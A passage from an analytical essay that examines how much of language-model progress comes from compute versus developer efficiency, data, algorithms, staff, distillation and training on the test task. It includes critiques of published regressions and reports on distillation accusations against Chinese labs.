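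|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 93% | 95% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP (implied by the study) | 77% | 88% |
| 10²² FLOP | 52% | 81% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 34% | 78% |

None of these rows is more correct than the others. The choice of baseline developer matters in the same way. If OpenAI were the baseline instead of small developers, OpenAI's methods would, by definition, contribute nothing to GPT-4.5's score.

The wording of the claim also varies. The abstract by Mertens and colleagues refers to 80–90% of "performance differences" at the frontier, while MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), from the researchers' own group, refers to 80–90% of performance, the wording that matches the calculation.

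Comparing the two models avoids the problem, because the starting point cancels out. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 logits higher than Llama 2-70B. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 logits to extra compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the difference between OpenAI and Meta. The remaining −1.3 logits means GPT-4.5 did worse for an OpenAI model than Llama 2-70B did for a Meta model. On these figures, extra compute accounts for about 115% of the gain.

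That result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's compute, which the study puts at about ten times Epoch AI's estimate. The top of Epoch AI's range for the training run is 100,000 H100 chips for 165 days, which at 40% utilization would give only a seventh of the study's figure. With Epoch AI's central estimate, compute would account for 83% of the gain, and its share of GPT-4.5's total score would fall from 88% to 79%, only slightly above the 77% for Llama 2-70B. This would weaken the study's claim that the frontier has become more dependent on compute.

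The share of the gain attributed to compute also depends on the slope. Both models belong to the high-compute half of the sample, where the slope is 0.47. At that slope, compute accounts for 68% of the gain with the study's compute figure and 49% with Epoch AI's. Attenuation may have made this slope too low. Compute probably explains at least half of the gain, but the data can't support a figure as precise as 80–90%.

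Llama 2-70B was also not the best model of its time. GPT-4 came out four months earlier and led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, according to Epoch AI. Training compute grew 18-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in Epoch AI's figures, while Mertens and colleagues report nearly 5,000-fold growth for the frontier. Much of the increase they report comes from switching from an open-weight model to a much larger closed one.

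### Recounting DeepSeek-V3

Mertens and colleagues checked their results by removing the closed models whose compute came from LifeArchitect.ai. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model in the last period, with a score of 73.2%. They report that scale is still the main source of progress at the frontier.

The published breakdown contains an arithmetic error. Its components add up to 1.2 logits, but the stated total is 2.5, the same as the total for GPT-4.5. The two scores imply a total of 1.8. The contributions of compute, period and developer are consistent with the main regression, so the residual is probably wrong and should be about −0.1 instead of −0.7.

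Counting only V3's active parameters changes the result much more. It lowers the model's compute from 10^25.8 to 10^24.5 FLOP. The last column below shows the result of that change with the coefficients kept fixed.

| Contribution to the gain over Llama 2-70B (logits) | As published | Corrected to match the scores | With active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
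| Developer | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Model's own residual | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Total | +2.5 (stated) | +1.8 | +1.8 |

Compute's share of the gain falls from about four-fifths to a quarter. The largest share now comes from V3's residual, meaning the model did far better than its compute, date and developer would predict. A full refit would probably attribute some of this residual to DeepSeek's developer effect, raising the company from last place among the ten. It would also change the slope, since other mixture-of-experts models in the sample may need the same correction.

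The check was supposed to show that the conclusion about the frontier holds without guesses about closed models. With the active count, the result instead suggests that a lab could reach the open-weight frontier mainly through better methods.

### The 50-fold saving in small models

For smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer had used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. They attribute this reduction about equally to shared progress and to Nvidia's advantage over Google. Including small developers makes the reduction about 8,000-fold.

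Nvidia made Minitron 4B by shrinking Nemotron-4 15B, a model with 15.6 billion parameters that it had trained on 8 trillion tokens. Its researchers estimated which parts of the network mattered least, removed them, and retrained the smaller network on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original's predictions (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*).

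The study's compute figure for Minitron 4B matches the retraining alone (6 × 4.2 billion parameters × 94 billion tokens = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 10^21.4). Running the larger model to produce the predictions would have taken another 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training that model took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, six times as much as Flan-UL2. If all of this compute counted toward Minitron 4B, the compute needed for a score of 15% would have risen.

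The compute used to train the 15-billion-parameter model shouldn't all be attributed to one small model, since Nvidia could also use the large model itself and derive others from it. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that their method cut the compute needed to produce the full family of three models by a factor of 1.8. The 50-fold saving applies only when a company that already has a large model adds one more small one, so it is a poor guide to how much compute a newcomer would need.

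The same omission probably inflates Nvidia's developer effect. Minitron 8B scored 63.8% on MMLU after 94 billion tokens of retraining, while Nemotron-3 8B, which Nvidia trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7%. In a regression that leaves out the parent model, Minitron would appear to have used about a 40th of the compute to get the higher score.

### Other tests of the result

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5 with 785 models. Compute's share of the top model's score fell from 75% in the first period to 73% in the last. Shared progress was 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold in the original analysis, and the spread within developers was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold. The researchers suggest that some developers may have concentrated on mathematics. The scores aren't fully comparable because Hugging Face showed models four worked examples before each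 question, while Epoch AI, which supplied scores for 11 closed and large open-weight models, showed none.

They also tried two S-shaped curves that, unlike the logit, rise at different rates near the top and bottom, and got very similar results. This makes it less likely that the exact shape of the curve explains the findings, but it doesn't address errors in the compute figures.

Studies that predict benchmark scores support allowing for differences in efficiency, though usually by model family instead of by developer. Cai and colleagues found that a simple regression on compute with a separate intercept for each family predicted scores slightly better than their own more elaborate model. *Sloth* (2024) also uses information about a model family to predict how a larger member will perform before anyone trains it. Family terms can capture a developer's improvement between generations, which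 a single developer effect averages out. Mertens and colleagues didn't have enough models to let developer effects change over time.

Evidence from after the study's sample suggests a weaker link between compute and frontier capability. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. Many of the recent models were reasoning models, which the study excludes. At the study's estimated slope, tripling compute adds only 0.38 logits, so better training methods must have produced much of the improvement over that period.

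Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) nevertheless concludes that companies with a tenth of their rivals' compute probably can't make up the whole difference through efficiency. Its argument is about a company's total compute, including what it uses for experiments. This helps explain how compute can remain decisive even when the final training run doesn't grow much.

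## Algorithms, data and staff as explanations

A developer effect contains everything about a developer's models that compute and release date don't account for. Economists have a similar quantity, the Solow residual, which is the part of economic growth left over after they count increases in capital and labor. They usually treat it as technological progress, although it also picks up anything they left out or measured badly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws this comparison and gives the conventional model of AI progress:

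C = A × T

Here C is capability, T is training compute and A is algorithm quality. Researchers usually can't observe A, so they calculate it from C and T.

Collecting more models would give a more precise estimate of the residual but wouldn't show its cause. Finding the cause requires changing one ingredient while holding the others fixed. For example, Birch could train one model with Alder's code on Birch's text, and another with Birch's code on Alder's text. Real competitors rarely share their code and data, so researchers run such experiments on public methods and datasets, usually with very small models. The effect of staff is even harder to test because nobody can assign engineers to labs at random.

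### Changing the algorithm and keeping the data

Gundlach and colleagues varied the components of a small Transformer one at a time, including its optimizer and how it encodes word positions. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss on the same kind of text. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and switching between common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

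The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from the older LSTM design, gives a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold saving. A lab that multiplies the gains its engineers report for each change separately will therefore overestimate its own efficiency.

The total efficiency gain from better algorithms grows with training compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360 by extrapolating their own results to the compute of 2023, about 10²² FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that factor came from the switch to Transformers and the move to Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and data. The Chinchilla change improved efficiency 3.7-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total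 gain may be only about 20-fold.

These results make ordinary refinements an unlikely explanation for the largest developer effects. Both big changes were public before October 2022, when Mertens and colleagues' sample begins, and nearly all the models in that sample are Transformers. In these experiments, most of the refinements that still distinguished labs' designs each gave less than a twofold gain, while Microsoft's estimated advantage over small developers is 60-fold. However, the experiments used models with at most 30 million parameters and didn't cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

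They may also understate how much newer designs help at scale. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models from earlier research. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites scaling laws in which that gain grows with the training budget. It also reports changes to the Transformer whose gains also grow with compute. However, if researchers scale the learning rate and similar settings incorrectly, a design can appear to fall behind as models get larger even though the design isn't at fault.

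Algorithms whose gains grow with scale favor labs with more compute. A small lab might even discard a useful method because it barely helped in a small experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case where better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. A lab that had reached that limit would gain nothing from further algorithmic improvements until it obtained more chips.

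### Kimi K3's 2.5-fold gain

Labs run similar comparisons internally and sometimes publish the results. Before training Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model of July 2025, Moonshot compared two optimizers, Muon and the more common AdamW. With the same compute, model size and amount of data, Muon did better, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). This is a fairly clean test of one algorithm. But Moonshot also trained K2 on synthetic data (text written by a model) to get more out of its best sources, so K2's overall efficiency reflects both the optimizer and the data.

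Moonshot's figure for K3 covers an even broader set of changes. The company announced that K3's "overall scaling efficiency" was about 2.5 times K2's, and credited new architecture and refined training and data recipes (Kimi, 2026). The abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the same figure and explanation.

The number comes from scaling-law curves for pretraining, according to a newsletter's summary of the report, also titled *Kimi K3*. These curves show how performance improves with compute under a given recipe. If Moonshot compared the two recipes at equal loss, as is usual, K3's needs 40% as much compute as K2's. This comparison is better controlled than a regression across developers, because Moonshot knows the compute and settings behind both curves. But it compares Moonshot only with its own earlier work, so it doesn't measure a developer effect. It also doesn't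 cover reinforcement learning, which Moonshot used heavily in K3.

At the slope of 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, a 2.5-fold gain equals about 3.6 points, or a little over three months of progress at the frontier. K3 came a year after K2. Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012–2023 implies that algorithms improved about 2.8-fold in an average year, so Moonshot seems to have roughly kept pace with the historical trend. The 2.5-fold gain alone is not evidence that Moonshot improved faster than its rivals.

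Only part of the gain has a separate estimate. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, attribute a 1.25-fold gain to attention residuals, which let each layer of the network draw directly on the output of much earlier layers. If gains multiplied, everything else would have to account for the remaining factor of two.

Much of the new architecture may have contributed little to that factor. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes most of the changes, apart from attention residuals, as ways to make the model more efficient to run. Idle parameters probably don't explain the rest either, because K3's ratio of total to active parameters is 27 (2.78 trillion to 104 billion), lower than K2's 32. The training and data recipes are therefore plausible sources of much of the gain, but Moonshot's single figure can't confirm this.

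### Choosing better text

Data selection is easier to test because researchers can train the same model on different subsets of the same web pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which includes work done at Apple, compared selection methods by training more than 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP.

Its new method, benchmark-targeted ranking, selects web pages that resemble benchmark questions. The researchers took more than 14,000 questions from the benchmarks' training sets, which are separate from the questions used for scoring. They converted the questions and ten million web pages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ranked the pages by how closely they matched any of the questions. They then trained a simple classifier on these rankings and used it to score the rest of the collection. By default, they kept the top 10% of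 the text.

Models trained on the selected text needed 4.7 times less compute to match models trained on unfiltered text, and 2.1 times less to match models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a dataset that other researchers had already filtered carefully. The older filter alone therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 2.2. These are large effects for a choice that doesn't change the architecture or appear in the compute count.

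The method improved results on nine of ten tasks, even though the researchers had removed pages that overlapped with the test questions. But selecting data for those ten benchmarks weakened the models' broader abilities. When the researchers instead selected for 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat those trained with older filters on the original ten. So the gain was partly general and partly specific to the tests. A regression on one benchmark can't separate the two, and a developer that chose its data with MMLU in mind would look more efficient on a similar test like MMLU-Pro than it really is.

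The best amount of filtering also depended on scale. At 10²⁰ FLOP, models did best on the top 3% of the text. Extrapolating the results to 10²³ FLOP suggested that keeping the top 30% would be best. Larger models need more text and benefit from more variety, so a very selective dataset helps a small model most.

### Six years of data and model recipes

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied both data and algorithms to compare their contributions directly. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. The recipes ranged from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier.

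They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by their loss, because loss depends on which text a model has to predict. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Patel and Han also report that data and recipes together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year. That compounds to 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold saving from multiplying their separate gains. The newer recipes therefore add about 1.25-fold once the newer data are in place, and the newer data add about fourfold once the newer recipes are in place. Data contribute more in either order, but each one's share of the progress depends on which the researcher counts first. Gundlach and colleagues' separate gains shrank in the same way when they combined them.

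Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. The corresponding compute multipliers still may not multiply together, since scores don't rise at a constant rate with the logarithm of compute.

Their largest runs used about 1/330,000 of the compute of DeepSeek-V3, and both results could change at DeepSeek-V3's scale. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also argue that much research on model design made larger training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable. An experiment with tiny models doesn't measure this benefit.

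The choice of benchmark matters too. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse on these tests than models trained on OpenWebText. But the tests mostly consist of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and the Pile models might have done better on a test of programming.

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, reached a similar view of the past but saw signs that algorithms were beginning to contribute more, including the spread of Muon and new forms of attention. Beren's example of reinforcement learning shows how hard it is to separate algorithms from data. Reinforcement learning needed better algorithms, but it also needed models that could solve some problems on the first attempts, and those models came partly from better data.

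### Microsoft's Phi models

Data may help explain why Microsoft has one of the two largest effects in the regression by Mertens and colleagues. Microsoft's technical reports describe training its small Phi models on heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text, some of it in the style of textbooks and exercises. If models learn more per token from such text, they will score well for their compute.

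Data filtering alone can't easily explain the size of Microsoft's effect. Benchmark-targeted ranking reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 4.7 compared with unfiltered text. At the regression's slope, that is equivalent to 0.53 logits, or 38% of Microsoft's 1.41. Even the 12-fold reduction from six years of better public data would be equivalent to only 0.85 logits. These comparisons are rough because the benchmarks differ and because many of the small developers in the baseline group fine-tuned models that already had good data.

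Synthetic text could explain the rest of Phi's advantage, but some of that advantage would then come from the larger model that wrote the text. The regression leaves out that model's compute, as it does for the parent of Nvidia's Minitron models. Textbook-style exercises may also resemble MMLU-Pro's exam questions, in which case Phi's score overstates its ability at other tasks.

Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek almost disappears among larger models. This is consistent with the finding that careful data selection helps small models most, but also with the other explanations. A direct test would be to train Phi's architecture on ordinary filtered web text with the same compute, then compare that model with the original Phi on benchmarks that don't resemble textbook exercises.

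### Pay, careers and experiments

None of the main regressions, including those by Mertens, Ruan, Zhang and their colleagues, has a measure of talent. They therefore can't separate the effect of better researchers from the effects of data and everything else they leave out.

Adding a variable for staff wouldn't easily solve this. If Alder always pays its researchers twice as much as Birch, a regression with a separate term for each lab can't separate the effect of pay from the effects of anything else that stays constant at Alder. A researcher could instead compare the developer effects with pay or experience, but Mertens and colleagues estimated only ten such effects, some very imprecisely.

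Pay is indirect evidence that American labs have an advantage in staff. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho suspects this is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But salaries also depend on the local job market and on how much money a company has, so they are a weak measure of how much a researcher improves a model.

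The backgrounds of DeepSeek's staff suggest that a lab can do well without recruiting from American companies. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. This shows that China can train capable researchers, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's are better than OpenAI's, or how much of DeepSeek's efficiency is due to them.

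Researchers' moves between labs could provide stronger evidence. If a team left one lab for another and the second lab's next models scored higher relative to the regression line, staff would be a more convincing explanation. But the second lab might have bought more chips or better data at the same time. Researchers also move to organizations with less compute as well as to those with more. People have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French company with less compute, and many others have left universities for the richest labs.

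Skill is also hard to separate from the compute available for experiments. A good researcher picks promising ideas, but a lab with more chips can test more of them and check whether they still work at scale. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Ho. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two companies combined. If Anthropic's training recipes are better, the reason could be its staff, its experiments or both.

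### Can a lab with a tenth of the compute out-invent its rivals?

In April 2026, Ho considered whether labs could overcome a tenfold shortage of compute by inventing better methods or copying them. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps the other. If both labs adopt a method that doubles their efficiency, one still has ten times the effective compute of the other.

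Ho thinks richer labs probably invent faster than poorer ones. They can run more experiments and pay for the most sought-after researchers, and they gain more from methods that improve with scale. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Scarcity still gives poorer labs a reason to innovate, and a lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. DeepSeek, for example, developed more efficient methods for attention and reinforcement learning.

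That record is weaker evidence than it seems. As Ho acknowledges, some of these ideas may not have needed much compute. Google trained the larger version of the original Transformer on eight chips in three and a half days. Rich labs may also have produced more breakthroughs because they employed more of the people working on language models.

Copying an AI system takes fewer resources than inventing one, and it can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Their system used roughly half the compute and scored 80.3% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the original. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, several labs produced their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of o1's training compute is ten times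 its estimate for DeepSeek's R1, one of these models.

Open-weight developers also adopt each other's methods quickly. Kimi K3 took its compressed attention from DeepSeek-V2 and built on DeepSeek-V3's method for distributing work among experts, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot then published the software for its own form of attention. By November 2026, Raschka notes, the updated K3.1 Pro used DeepSeek's sparse attention in 24 of its 93 layers. GLM-5.3-Flash combined Moonshot's attention with two methods from DeepSeek.

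This exchange lets each lab benefit from experiments that the others paid for. That benefit, and the fact that a lab that is behind has more to copy than the leader, are probably the best arguments against Ho's view of imitation. OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same reports, but they learn less from methods they already know.

Ho replies that copying takes time, since a lab has to work out what its rival did and then perhaps spend three months on a new training run. But this delay sets the lab back modestly. If software improves sixfold a year, a three-month delay leaves the lab behind by a factor of 1.6. A ten-month delay, long enough for both the training run and a reconstruction as slow as AlphaFold's, leaves it behind by a factor of 4.5.

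The larger obstacle is that the rival still has the method after it is copied, so even immediate and perfect copying would only make the two labs equally efficient. The tenfold difference in compute would remain. In a regression, a method that everyone adopts within the same period counts as shared progress, so it moves the whole line instead of lifting one lab above it. Copying can therefore explain why Chinese models keep up with the common line, but not why a Chinese model would be more efficient than the American models it imitates, unless its developer also improved on the method, had better data or trained on those models' outputs.

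## Distillation and training for the test

Copying a rival's methods can bring a lab's models up to the common regression line, but distilling a stronger model or training on material that resembles the benchmark can put them above it. Both practices raise scores while adding almost nothing to the recorded compute, so the gain appears as efficiency in the regression.

### What the teacher's compute buys

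How a developer distills a stronger model, called the teacher, depends on its access to that model. If it has the teacher's weights, it can train its own model, the student, to match the teacher's predicted probabilities, as Nvidia did with Minitron. A customer who uses the teacher over the internet usually gets only text, and so trains the student on the teacher's answers to a large set of questions. Anson Ho of Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text alone, but most people now use it for both methods.

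The student learns from the teacher's worked solutions, which it might never have found on its own. The teacher's developer has already spent the compute to find them, by pretraining a large model and then rewarding it over many attempts, and copying them takes far less. Ho says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on that much text takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the compute that went into R1.

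Suppose Birch fine-tunes its small model on answers from Alder Large, and the model's score rises from 30% to 42% while its recorded compute stays at about 10²⁴ FLOP. Its residual against the original line goes from −6 points to +6, so it now looks as efficient as Alder Small. If a researcher added all of Alder Large's compute to the model's own, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the residual would be −6.5 points. As with Minitron, a fair count would lie between the two.

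The teacher's ability limits how far imitation can take a student. Distillation is therefore more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models after DeepSeek fine-tuned them on 800,000 samples generated with its R1 model. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned models. The table includes two closed models that don't reason at length before answering.

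| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
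| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | undisclosed | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% |

The smallest student beat both closed models on the two mathematics tests but scored only nine points above guessing on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student to come close to GPT-4o on that test had 7 billion parameters, and even the largest trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI converted the students' results into pretraining compute and found a several-fold saving on GPQA Diamond, compared with more than a hundredfold on MATH.

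The difference probably comes from what each test requires. Competition mathematics requires many correct steps in a row but relatively few facts, and R1's samples show how to work through and check such steps. GPQA also requires knowledge of biology, chemistry and physics. A student model has to learn most of that in pretraining, and a small one can store less of it.

Comparing the students with GPT-4o also mixes the effect of having a teacher with the effect of reasoning training, which helps with mathematics even without a teacher. DeepSeek ran a cleaner comparison by training Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher. That model scored 91.6% on MATH-500 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond. The distilled version of the same size scored only 2.7 points higher on MATH-500, where both were near the ceiling, and 7.1 points higher on GPQA Diamond. At Denain's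 slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, 7.1 points correspond to a compute multiplier of 3.9.

The teacher may matter more for smaller students. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning alone did little to improve a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score. It worked better on Qwen2-Math-7B, which reached 22.3%. The distilled 7B student reached 55.5%, but it started from a newer base model.

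### A several-fold saving

In April 2026, Ho estimated that distillation could let a lab reach nearly the same broad capabilities with several times less compute, but called the evidence patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's effect. Ho's other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

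The mini models are weaker evidence than they seem. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored six ECI points higher than GPT-5 mini. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, a developer that cut training compute 4.6-fold would expect to lose six points even without distillation. If GPT-5 mini is several times smaller than GPT-5 and was trained on a similar amount of text, it may lie close to the ordinary trend line.

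Ho adds four caveats:

- Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size kept the same broad abilities.
- Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general, especially at recalling facts.
- Leading labs can keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.
- A lab still needs its own reinforcement learning to produce a model that reasons well in many settings.

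Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. A fourfold saving, for example, would leave a 2.5-fold gap and recover about 7 of the 12 points on GPQA Diamond. On the ECI scale, it would be worth 5.4 points, or about five months of progress at the frontier. Some estimates put the whole Chinese lag at about that length, so how much Chinese labs rely on distillation matters a great deal.

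### The accusations against Chinese labs

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Ho estimates that MiniMax, the heaviest user, could have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. The table uses the same rate for the other two labs.

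| Lab | Exchanges | Implied tokens | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.2 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 26 billion | Agentic work, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 100 billion | Agentic coding, tool use |

DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude number less than a fifth of the samples it used to distill R1. If Anthropic's count is nearly complete, text from Claude can't explain much of DeepSeek's efficiency. MiniMax and Moonshot had more than enough exchanges for distillation on that scale. The amount of text may understate Claude's value to DeepSeek, however, because DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and grades can guide reinforcement learning without providing text to imitate. DeepSeek could also have used other models as teachers. OpenAI made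 similar accusations early in the year, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also claimed that the labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The evidence for that is much weaker, since Anthropic could see the requests but not how much they improved the resulting models. Anthropic also competes with these labs and advocates for export controls. MiniMax did seem to value the data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

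The US government made similar accusations. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* reported.

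In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI). According to *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026), the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies also listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

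*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (Reuters, November 2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, which showed Chinese organizations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

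The second view fits the available measurements better. Even a several-fold saving leaves part of a tenfold gap unexplained. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain between Kimi K2 and K3 was also calculated from pretraining curves, while the known distillation campaigns mostly sought material suited to post-training. However, nobody outside these labs has measured how much their strongest models gained from the outputs of American models.

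The timing of Chinese progress is also inconclusive. scaling01 found that leading Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and suggested distillation as one possible cause. But the US agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, months before this faster improvement began. scaling01's other possible explanations include targeted training on the kinds of tasks in the index, the relative ease of catching up, and the choice to look at the two fastest-improving Chinese labs. On ECI, the Chinese trend was not catching up with the American one.

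Even a reliable estimate of how much Chinese labs gain from distillation would not be enough to correct a regression, because American labs distill models too. Scaling01 thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models. A researcher who added the teacher's compute only for Chinese models would make American models look more efficient than they are.

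### Giving every model the same practice

A model that has memorized leaked test questions will score too high, a problem called contamination. Developers can also raise scores by training on material of the same kind as the test, such as multiple-choice questions from other exams. Some include this material in pretraining, and others choose the mix of pretraining text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call these practices training on the test task. They don't consider them cheating, but they show that they can distort comparisons between models.

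They studied 56 base models, meaning models that developers had pretrained but not fine-tuned, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Their regression was:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + residual

Here r is the score from guessing, C is pretraining compute, and c is the point on the log scale where scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore a period effect, which is how far newer models lead older ones at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

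Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead disappeared. With a more flexible compute term in the regression, the remaining lead was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K estimate is too imprecise to rule out a lead of about 6 points.

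The practice used very little compute. Each model trained on 30 million tokens of multiple-choice material three times. For a model pretrained on two trillion tokens, that adds less than 1/20,000 to training compute.

Differences between developers also disappeared. Before the practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked much more efficient than Meta's Llama 2 or Pythia, an older family trained on the Pile. Afterward, all three followed similar trend lines. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on the test task may be the main way developers improved the efficiency that Ruan and colleagues estimated for each family.

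They also compared models trained on both English and Chinese text with models trained mainly on English. At equal compute, the bilingual models led by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, but no significant difference remained after both groups had the same exam practice. The bilingual group included Chinese families such as Baichuan, InternLM and Skywork, so their apparent efficiency may have come mostly from exam practice. These are small models from 2023 and early 2024, and the result may not apply to today's Chinese flagships.

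### Question format and newer benchmarks

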